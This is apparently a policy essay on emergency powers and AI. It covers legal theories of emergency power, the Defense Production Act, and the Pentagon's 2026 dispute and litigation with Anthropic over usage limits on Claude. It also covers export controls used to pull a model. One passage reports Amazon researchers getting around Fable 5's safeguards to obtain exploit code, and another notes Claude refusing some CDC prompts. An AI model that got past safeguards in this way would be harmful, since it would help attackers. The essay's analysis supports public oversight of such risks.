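If only the executive can see the intelligence, nobody outside it can tell a real emergency from an invented one. An AI race is especially prone to this problem because the key fact, how close a rival is to a breakthrough, would probably be classified. The Yale Law Journal essay *Manufactured Emergencies* proposes that judges stop deferring when they have reason to believe officials are lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it. Judges would also have to examine the facts themselves, but as Posner points out, the government won't share them.

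Posner and Vermeule are less trusting of presidents than a scathing review in The American Conservative suggests when it accuses them of believing that presidents "can be trusted to act like statesmen". Their paper *The Credible Executive* (2007) lists presidents who deceived the public, among them Franklin Roosevelt, who claimed in 1940 to be determined to stay out of the war, and Eisenhower, who denied that American spy planes were flying over the Soviet Union. The public can't easily tell a good president from a bad one, because a bad president can say whatever a good one would. Posner and Vermeule worry just as much that the public won't believe an honest president.

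Posner and Vermeule's solution is for presidents to accept limits that would hamper a dishonest one. A president could set up an independent commission, make decisions more openly, or agree to strict liability, which means paying for abuses even if no one proves fault. Roosevelt appointed two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, to run the War and Navy Departments, where they could have exposed wrongdoing. Truman worked with a Republican senator, Arthur Vandenberg, to win support for resisting the Soviet Union. But Truman also set out to frighten the public, which Posner and Vermeule say may have led to the McCarthy era.

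A president running a secret AI program could do as Roosevelt did and give experts from the other party access to the models and test results. That would help more against lying than against honest mistakes, which Posner and Vermeule tend to neglect. They write that when an executive faithfully serves the public, constraints are "all cost and no benefit". But the nurses in Holmes's story were faithful too, and they still checked the blood twice because they could make mistakes. A disaster with misaligned AI would most likely begin with well-meaning people who missed something.

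The executive may also know less than the deference thesis assumes. Its intelligence agencies may know how far China has got with AI, but developers hold the information about how their own models behave and, if California's attorney general is right about OpenAI, don't always volunteer it.

Posner's final safeguard is the voters. He says a president can hide how the government fights terrorism but can't hide an attack that kills civilians, and so has a strong incentive to get the policy right. Voters would have much less evidence for judging a president's decision to waive a safety test for an AI model. The model might work well for years, and if it had a dangerous flaw, the flaw might not show until someone else was in office.

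## The view that emergency powers can be limited in advance

Higgs expects governments to keep much of the power they gain in a crisis, and Posner and Vermeule would let them use it with little interference. A third group of scholars accepts parts of both views. They agree that emergencies are real and that a government sometimes has to act before anyone can debate, but they argue that legislators can decide in calm times how much power it will get, for how long, and who can take it back.

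The best argument for defining emergency powers in advance is that a rule without exceptions tends to break completely. Ackerman (2004) warned in *The Emergency Constitution*, an essay on terrorism, that if civil liberties seem to require paralysis after an attack, politicians will sweep them aside and win applause for it. Suppose a law requires a three-month safety review of every frontier model and doesn't allow a shorter one. A president who expects war within a week will probably ignore it, and no other rule will require even a three-day test.

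### The Roman dictatorship and Rossiter's criteria

The usual model is the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. In a crisis the Senate could ask the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to name a dictator. A consul could not name himself, so he had good reason to refuse unless the danger was serious. The dictator held the power of life and death, but the Senate still controlled his money, and he could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. He had to leave office within six months. Ackerman writes that none of the roughly ninety dictators appointed over three hundred years overstayed this limit.

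The limits on the Roman dictatorship worked until men with loyal armies wanted to break them. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, after winning a civil war, and held it without a time limit. Caesar took it for life in 44 BC.

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter tried to turn this history into general rules in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), which draws eleven criteria from Rome and the crisis governments of Germany, France, Britain and the United States. A government should take emergency powers only when it needs them to preserve the state and its constitution, and should set out at the start how they will end. It should act under law, intrude no more than the crisis requires, and make no permanent changes. It should represent every group that supports the constitution, and its officials should answer afterwards for everything they did. The people who will hold the powers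 should not decide when those powers begin or end. The powers should end with the crisis, and the country should then return as fully as possible to its earlier condition.

The National Emergencies Act does not meet the last two of Rossiter's criteria, since the president both declares an emergency and renews it. Rossiter thought democracies should accept even "the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself" to survive. But his criteria are only advice, and he did not say who should enforce them.

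It also matters whether emergency powers come from the constitution or from ordinary law, a distinction Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) draw in *The Law of the Exception*. They observe that established democracies now rarely use constitutional emergency powers, even when they have them. Ordinary laws leave the constitution in force and let courts review what the government does. But like other laws, they can stay in force after the emergency ends.

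South Africa shows how much a government's choice of legal basis can matter. Its constitution has some of the strictest emergency rules anywhere, but for COVID-19 the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister then extended it month by month for two years without a vote in parliament.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wanted a mechanism that would end an emergency without relying on anyone's restraint. Under his proposal, the executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not sitting. After that, the emergency would lapse unless legislators voted to continue it, and each renewal would need a larger majority, which he calls the "supermajoritarian escalator".

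In a chamber of 100 seats where everyone votes and a tie fails, it works like this, taking two months for each period:

| Time since the declaration | Votes needed to continue | Votes that end it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 week | 51 | 50 |
| About 2 months | 60 | 41 |
| About 4 months | 70 | 31 |
| About 6 months, and every 2 months after that | 80 | 21 |

A government with 65 loyal members would win the first two votes but would need five opponents to win the third. In the version Ackerman wrote for The American Prospect, both houses of Congress have to approve, so after six months 21 senators could end an emergency that every member of the House supported. Under present American law, 34 senators can keep an emergency going, because that is enough to sustain a president's veto. Under Ackerman's proposal, a president also could not get around a defeat by declaring the same emergency again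 the next morning, because the threshold for a new declaration would start at the level of the lost vote and fall back in two-month steps.

The rising threshold is meant to change behavior well before the last vote. A president who will need the opposition's support in four months has a reason to use the powers with restraint now. Legislators can vote yes early, when emotions are strong and only 51 votes are needed, and later cite that vote to defend themselves when they vote no.

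But a president who needs opposition votes has a reason to hide mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents, and let those committees decide what to publish. After the emergency, a committee with an opposition majority would investigate the whole episode and report within a year.

South Africa's constitution uses a simple form of rising vote threshold. Parliament can approve an emergency by a bare majority, first for up to 21 days and then for up to three months, but every later extension needs 60%. When Ackerman wrote, the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats (66.5%), so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without opposition votes. He therefore wants the threshold to rise to 80%.

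### Gross's alternative: break the law openly

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides the field into legalists, who want the law to cover every crisis, and extralegalists, who think serious crises require action outside it. Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is an extralegalist. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he worries that emergency powers seep into ordinary law, partly because court rulings that approve them survive as precedents. He would leave the law unchanged but let officials break it when they believe a catastrophe requires it, provided they admit this publicly and seek approval afterwards. Legislators might then protect the official from lawsuits, or a prosecutor might bring charges. Officials are supposed to be careful because they don't know which will happen.

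Abraham Lincoln came close to this in 1861, when he suspended habeas corpus on his own authority and then defended the decision to Congress. In 1863 Congress authorized suspensions and shielded officials who had carried out his orders.

Ackerman replies that officials who have learned to make a virtue of lawlessness may stir up more panic and keep breaking the law. With AI, how well the public can judge such acts depends on what the official does. Ordering a company to switch off a data center without legal authority is visible and can be over in days, so the public could judge it fairly soon. An official who used an untested model in a classified program would have every reason to keep it secret, and approval afterwards would mean little if the model's flaws took years to appear.

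### Would the limits hold?

David Cole, then a law professor at Georgetown, made the most thorough attack on the escalator in *The Priority of Morality* (2004). He argues that legislatures protect liberty even less reliably than courts do in a crisis. Congress repeatedly funded the camps that held Japanese Americans in the Second World War. Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, it passed the Patriot Act, which expanded powers of search and detention, by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 357 to 66 in the House. Both votes would have cleared even the 80% threshold, and fear could presumably produce such a majority five times.

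The reply is that fear usually fades, and only a fifth of one chamber has to recover from it for the escalator to work. In a House of 435, 88 votes would block a renewal at the top threshold. Ackerman points to an American Civil Liberties Union scorecard on which 115 House members of that Congress sided with the union on 80% of 15 issues. This is encouraging, but siding with the union on 15 ordinary votes is much easier than ending an emergency and taking the blame for the next attack. Ackerman admits that if attacks come often enough, no legal structure will save civil liberties.

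Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's plan undermines itself, because politicians prone enough to panic and abuse to need such limits would have little reason to adopt or obey them. Posner and Vermeule later made the same objection to constitutional theory in general. Timing partly answers the objection to Ackerman, since people who panic after an attack may have been calm a year earlier, and South Africans did write an escalator, which requires a larger majority for later renewals, into their constitution. But an American version would be an ordinary statute, which Congress could repeal by a simple majority. Ackerman imagines a Senate that votes 75 to 25 for a renewal, falls short of the required 80, and then tries to abolish the rule. He hopes that such an open attack on the framework would alarm the public. It might, but the limit would then depend on the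 public's reaction rather than on the voting rule.

An open-ended danger raises a different problem, because the 21 senators who end an emergency might be wrong to do so. Cole notes that al Qaeda was still a deadly threat more than two years after September 11, and that people can respond to danger with denial as well as panic. A race to build advanced AI also has no obvious end.

Defenders reply that a minority that blocks the renewal of emergency powers can't stop the country from responding, because the 79 senators who lose the vote still have more than enough votes to pass an ordinary law. If a danger will last for decades, they argue, legislators should deal with it through permanent legislation, with hearings and amendments. Emergency powers only need to last until that legislation is written.

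I find it harder to answer two of the other objections.

Most of the harm may come before the rising majorities have any effect. Cole expects most detentions to happen in the first weeks after an attack, when the government needs only a bare majority or no vote at all. Officials can also avoid the limits by using other laws, according to a critical review in The New York Review of Books. South Africa's government used other laws during COVID-19, and Cole found that only three domestic detentions after September 11 relied on emergency powers.

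### An emergency clause for AI

Ackerman designed his plan for terrorist attacks, which he thinks can kill huge numbers of people without destroying an established democracy. He concedes that a threat to the state's existence might justify unlimited emergency powers. People who fear losing an AI race could argue that they face such a threat, but waiving a safety test could also create one.

His trigger also needs changing. He would allow an emergency only after an actual attack, because politicians can't fake an attack but can always find a secret report that warns of danger. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that waiting for a catastrophe may be too late with misaligned AI, and they want Congress to authorize a system of government approval well before any emergency. An AI clause could use two triggers. Evidence of serious danger would be enough to pause a model for a few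 days, while waiving a safety check would require an attack or another event that outsiders can verify. The pause should be short because a rival could pull ahead during it.

Rome's rule against self-appointment suggests that a department should not be able to waive tests for a model it wants to use. The president could declare an emergency for a week, but someone outside that department would have to agree, and Congress would then vote.

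The clause should also list what nobody may suspend. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, complain that Ackerman leaves the government's emergency powers vague, which would be dangerous here. Barnett's work on what can be undone offers a basis for deciding what to list. A government can shorten a permit deadline and inspect the site later, but it can't recall published weights. The list would therefore include security for the weights, a ban on publishing an untested model, and at least a short test for dangerous capabilities and loss of control. It would also include incident reports, whistleblower protection and access to the courts, because legislators can't judge a renewal without information. Ackerman protects political speech for much the same reason.

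Two months is probably too long for the first period, since a developer could release a model and build it into thousands of systems in that time. Canada's Emergencies Act sets different limits for different dangers, from 30 days for threats to public order to 120 days for war. Thirty days would suit a waiver of the checks required before release. Every waiver would lapse when the emergency did, and any model that had skipped a test would have to pass it within a month or be withdrawn, which only works while the developer still controls every copy.

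The government would publish each waiver, along with the check it affects, the reason for it and its end date. It could keep test questions and military details secret from the public, but not from an oversight committee with an opposition majority.

Finally, Congress would have to make this clause the only legal way to suspend the checks it covers, or officials would use older statutes. Even that might fail. A 1978 law made its procedures the only legal means of wiretapping for foreign intelligence inside the United States, but after September 11 the Bush administration secretly ran a program without the required warrants. So far Congress has taken up only parts of the problem, in a House bill to narrow the Defense Production Act and in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

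### Where the three views part

The three views disagree on four questions that evidence can help to settle.

1. What does the law allow? Higgs would expect officials to stretch old statutes to cover AI. Posner and Vermeule think they need that freedom, and Ackerman thinks careful drafting can restrain them.
2. Does emergency power loosen or tighten control of AI? A government afraid of a rival may waive tests, while one afraid of the models may halt them.
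3. Do suspended checks return? Higgs expects them to come back only in part, and Ackerman expects them to return if continuing the emergency keeps getting harder. Posner and Vermeule think that some should stay weaker if the danger lasts.
4. Does losing the checks raise the danger from misaligned AI? It does if they catch flaws that developers would otherwise miss. If they mostly produce paperwork, Posner and Vermeule's case for speed becomes much stronger.

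## What the Defense Production Act can demand of an AI developer

Much of what an American president could order an AI company to do in a crisis depends on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed early in the Korean War. Unlike the powers available through the National Emergencies Act, the DPA's main powers do not require a declared emergency. The president only has to consider their use "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

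### The powers in the Act

Three parts of the Defense Production Act are still in force, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Title I lets the government give orders to companies, Title III lets it finance them, and Title VII contains definitions and several other powers.

Under Title I, an agency can place a rated order, which a company must accept and fill ahead of other customers' orders. Orders rated DO come before ordinary orders, and orders rated DX come before both. The Pentagon keeps DX for its most urgent programs. In 2024, the US-China commission wanted that rating for AI supplies. The rating passes down the supply chain, so a rated order to an AI developer could also bind the cloud company that rents it chips.

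Title I also contains a broader power, called allocation. The president may distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defense requires. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, calls this the sort of language that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The government has rarely used the power outside the Korean War, when it divided aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories, and the COVID-19 pandemic, when it redirected medical supplies.

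Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but its executives would have to take the risk of prison seriously. The government can also ask a judge to order the company to comply.

Title III works through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Developers don't have to accept this support, though one that relied on a government loan might find it harder to refuse the government's next request. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for the 2027 fiscal year, more than twice what Congress had appropriated for the Act since 2020.

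Title VII lets the government demand information from companies. It also contains a liability clause, and it protects competitors from antitrust law when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored. In June 2026, after the war with Iran had strained American stocks of interceptor missiles, President Trump allowed weapons makers to use such agreements (The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026)). The law requires a formal finding first, and in a memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trump found conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

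AI companies could use the Act's antitrust protection to proceed more cautiously or to speed up development. Rival developers might compare the dangerous behavior they find in their models, or agree to delay a release together, which antitrust law would normally make risky. They might also pool their chips to build a more capable model sooner. The Act requires the attorney general to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work, but that finding would not address whether the joint project was safe.

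### Why the wording matters so much

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, because a strike threatened to cut off supplies for the war in Korea. The companies sued. Two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave him that power.

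At the time, the DPA allowed the government to take property. Truman's lawyers had chosen not to use this power because they thought its procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis, and Congress let it lapse in 1953. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

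An official who wants to command an AI developer needs a statute whose text authorizes the order, even if the country is at war and the order would help win it. Lawyers therefore have to argue about what counts as a "service" or a "condition" in the Defense Production Act, which was written with steel mills and tank factories in mind, even when the underlying disagreement is about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

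### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden applied the Act to AI in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which relied on the government's power to obtain information under Title VII. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no known model had reached at the time. Their developers had to give the government their training plans, their measures for protecting the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

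The order did not require developers to pass a test or wait for approval, but it was still useful because officials can't respond to a danger they don't know about. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule, and Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He could end the reporting duty without asking Congress because it rested on a presidential order.

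Some Republicans had called even this modest use of the Act an overreach. A year after the order's repeal, a Republican administration threatened to use Title I, which is far more coercive.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

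In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a strategy memo, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also played down the risks of "imperfect alignment" in the memo.

Both sides had a serious argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth held that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call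 them in real time for any exception to the two limits. If that is accurate, a commander would understandably object.

Anthropic's limits on military use were weak because they were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. But the limit on autonomous warfare mattered for the risk from misaligned AI, because it was meant to keep a model out of a setting where Anthropic thought it unreliable and where a person might not review its decisions before it acted.

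On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead invoke the DPA to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused on February 26.

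### One company, three possible orders

Hegseth did not carry out the DPA threat, so no court has ruled on whether he could have. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on exactly what the Pentagon demanded. He is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, but he concedes a good deal to the government in this analysis.

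#### Priority access to Claude as it is

If the Pentagon had placed a rated order for Claude that kept both limits in the contract and asked only for priority over other customers, the government would almost certainly win any dispute. It would rely on the plain words of Title I and on long practice, which includes orders for software and computing services. Anthropic could look for a practical reason to refuse, such as being unable to deliver on time, but it would have little basis for objecting in principle.

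Even this order could weaken a check without anyone waiving a safety rule. A developer has a limited number of chips, and its safety staff need some of them to test the next model. If a very large DX order took up the spare capacity, the company might have to postpone the tests or release the model with fewer of them.

#### The same model without the contract limits

This was probably what Hegseth wanted. The government would argue that Claude without the two limits is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, sold on different terms. The regulations let a company reject a rated order from a buyer who won't or can't accept its usual terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, and the allocation power lets the president set conditions.

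Anthropic would reply that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them, which would make what the Pentagon wants a new product. Baker points out that some agencies think the Act can force a company to supply things it doesn't ordinarily make, but that the text never clearly says so. Under the major questions doctrine, courts have also become skeptical of officials who find vast powers in vague wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

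Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analyzed how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein that neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government. Evidence from the later lawsuit strengthens that view a little, because Anthropic itself established that the limits had no technical component, which makes it harder to call Claude without them a different product. The government is slightly more likely to win, but a judge who took the major questions doctrine seriously could rule against it.

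#### A retrained Claude

Removing the contract limits would not stop a model from refusing a task because of its training. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for this reason. The Pentagon might therefore have ordered Anthropic to train the safeguards out of the model.

The Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, and officials could describe retraining a model that way. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the regulations let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

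Rozenshtein compares this demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, finding that it would give the government a power Congress had chosen not to grant. The comparison isn't exact because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure, while the DPA explicitly grants a power to compel. Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves choices about what it will express, so forced retraining would violate the company's freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the First Amendment protects such choices.

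Anthropic would probably win a dispute over a demand to retrain Claude without safeguards. That is reassuring, because retraining would change the model's behavior more than any other demand. A limit removed from a contract can be restored in a new one, but retraining would produce a new set of weights, which somebody could copy or steal.

### A threat may be enough

Bullock expected a company under a formal order to comply under protest, since disobedience is a crime, and go straight to court. A judge can sometimes block an order within days. Until then, the Pentagon could use a model already on its own systems without the limits, and the company would have no way of knowing what the Pentagon had done.

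The government may never need to issue the order. Baker wrote that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. Legal uncertainty strengthens this leverage, because a company that fights the demand in court might lose. A quiet agreement leaves nothing for a court to review, and Congress may not hear of it.

The Anthropic case gives this argument only mixed support. The company publicly refused two days after Hegseth's threat. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too, but they did so before the threat, so commercial interest and the January memo may explain their decisions better than fear of the DPA. A smaller company with one large government customer would be a better test of Baker's point.

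### The designation and the two courts

When the deadline arrived, the administration punished Anthropic instead of compelling it to comply. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designations followed on March 3 under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

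One of the laws dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks through globalized computer supply chains. It lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. To do so, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify congressional committees.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked that designation in March, and the government appealed in April. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, and that nothing in the 2010 law let Hegseth bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo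 that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

Lin also held that the government had shown no urgency that could excuse acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond. She accepted that courts owe the executive deference on national security and that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check".

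Anthropic lost its claim, citing *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using Claude. Lin found that the company had cited contracting statutes only in passing and had not shown that the order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. The ruling doesn't weaken *Youngstown* much for future cases, because the government is in a stronger legal position when it declines to buy a product than when it seizes a steel mill or compels a company to supply a model.

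The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under it go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On April 8, that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI "during an active military conflict".

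On September 25 the same court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", and that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in keeping Claude in its systems (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

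For now, the 2018 law lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin rejected the wider ban on Anthropic across the government and among military contractors.

Both sides of the argument about emergency power can find support in these rulings. Congress wrote specific steps into the 2010 law that Lin could enforce, as Ackerman would hope. The appeals court acted more as Posner and Vermeule recommend, and was openly reluctant to second-guess the military during a war. If the government uses the DPA against an AI developer, it will probably also be during a war, and the outcome could depend on which approach the judges favor.

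### The Act's expiry and the bill to change it

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. The 2018 renewal ran until September 30, 2025, and Congress later moved the expiration date to September 30, 2026. The powers now probably expire on December 11, 2026. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap funding package in September extended a law on sharing cybersecurity information until that date. Congress appears to have extended the DPA too, because the administration announced up to $150 million in new Title III funding on October 8 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

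If Congress lets the Act lapse, the government will lose its power to place rated orders and the information-gathering power that Biden used. The antitrust protection and the liability clause are permanent.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would extend the temporary powers to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August.

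Its most important change would allow a president to use Title I's priority power only to address a national emergency that he had declared, a disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. The Congressional Research Service says this could restrict the executive, since today the president's own judgment about national defense is enough to use the power.

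Requiring a rated order to address a declared national emergency might not restrict the executive very much. Dozens of national emergencies are already in force, so a president who wanted a rated order for Claude could cite one of them or quickly declare another. The requirement would help mainly in court, where the government would have to explain how the order addressed that emergency. It could also backfire by giving presidents another reason to declare emergencies and prolong them.

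The president can currently skip notifying Congress about large Title III loans during a declared national emergency. H.R. 7688 would end that exception, but it would also raise the loan size that requires notice from $50 million to $100 million and let some subsidies and purchases above that amount go ahead without an act of Congress.

None of the Title I changes that the Service lists would settle whether the government may order a company to supply a product it does not make, or to drop its safety limits from one it does. The second and third demands depend on the answer. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the Act. Otherwise, a developer facing such an order would have to find out in court.

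## Whether emergency powers loosen or tighten control of AI models

Governments can use emergency powers to loosen or tighten control of AI models. In February 2026 the Pentagon cited national security when it demanded that Anthropic remove limits on its model. In June the Commerce Department gave the same reason for barring foreigners from two of the company's models, and Anthropic ended up withdrawing them from everyone. Critics of emergency power usually have the first kind of action in mind, in which a frightened government removes restrictions, but the second kind can also leave legislators, judges and the public little chance to object.

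### From a voluntary scheme to an order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House began drafting an order on such models. An early version gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but Trump rejected it because he worried it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly stopped opposing the order once the review period fell to 30 days.

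Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The order directs agencies to build a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order says it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

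The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part, or that the review could be too short to find the risks. It also describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks. As a result, a misaligned model might never qualify for review if it was mediocre at hacking.

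On June 9 Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for cyberdefense. Fable 5 was the same model with strong safeguards, and went on general sale. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

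What happened next is partly disputed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that officials turned to export controls as a last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known.

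At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### What the order achieved

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government more early access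 to its models, faster reports of serious ways around their safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

The immediate gain in safety looks small. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all eight could do it. The company has an interest in that result, and the government disclosed no specific finding that would let outsiders check it. The promised early access could matter more, if the government has the staff to do the testing. The Brennan Center noted in June that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the agencies in charge of setting up the tests, had lost a third of its staff.

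The order was also badly suited to the danger. An American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign one, and Rozenshtein warned that excluding foreign employees might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order targeted foreigners because export law is about foreigners. Such an order would work even less well against misaligned AI, since Anthropic could have complied fully while its American staff kept running the model inside the company.

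### Why Commerce needed no notice or hearing

Trump didn't declare an emergency to stop Fable. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent law, and on regulations under it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The Act allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a license to export something that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

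Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and doesn't publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish proposed rules and invite comments, and it lets people harmed by an agency's decision challenge it in court. A section of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from the Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. Judges can generally still hear a claim that an agency has violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under a statute, but people can't bring one against an order they don't know about. The public could read this order because Bloomberg published it on June 16.

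Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing mainly that using a model over the internet is not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* largely agrees, because users get answers to their prompts but never see the model's weights or code. Commerce itself said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would hardly be necessary if the law already covered it.

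The government's best reply is that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned about this. The Harvard essay answers that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States do not cover the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a skilled person can recover the source code from it with a lot of work.

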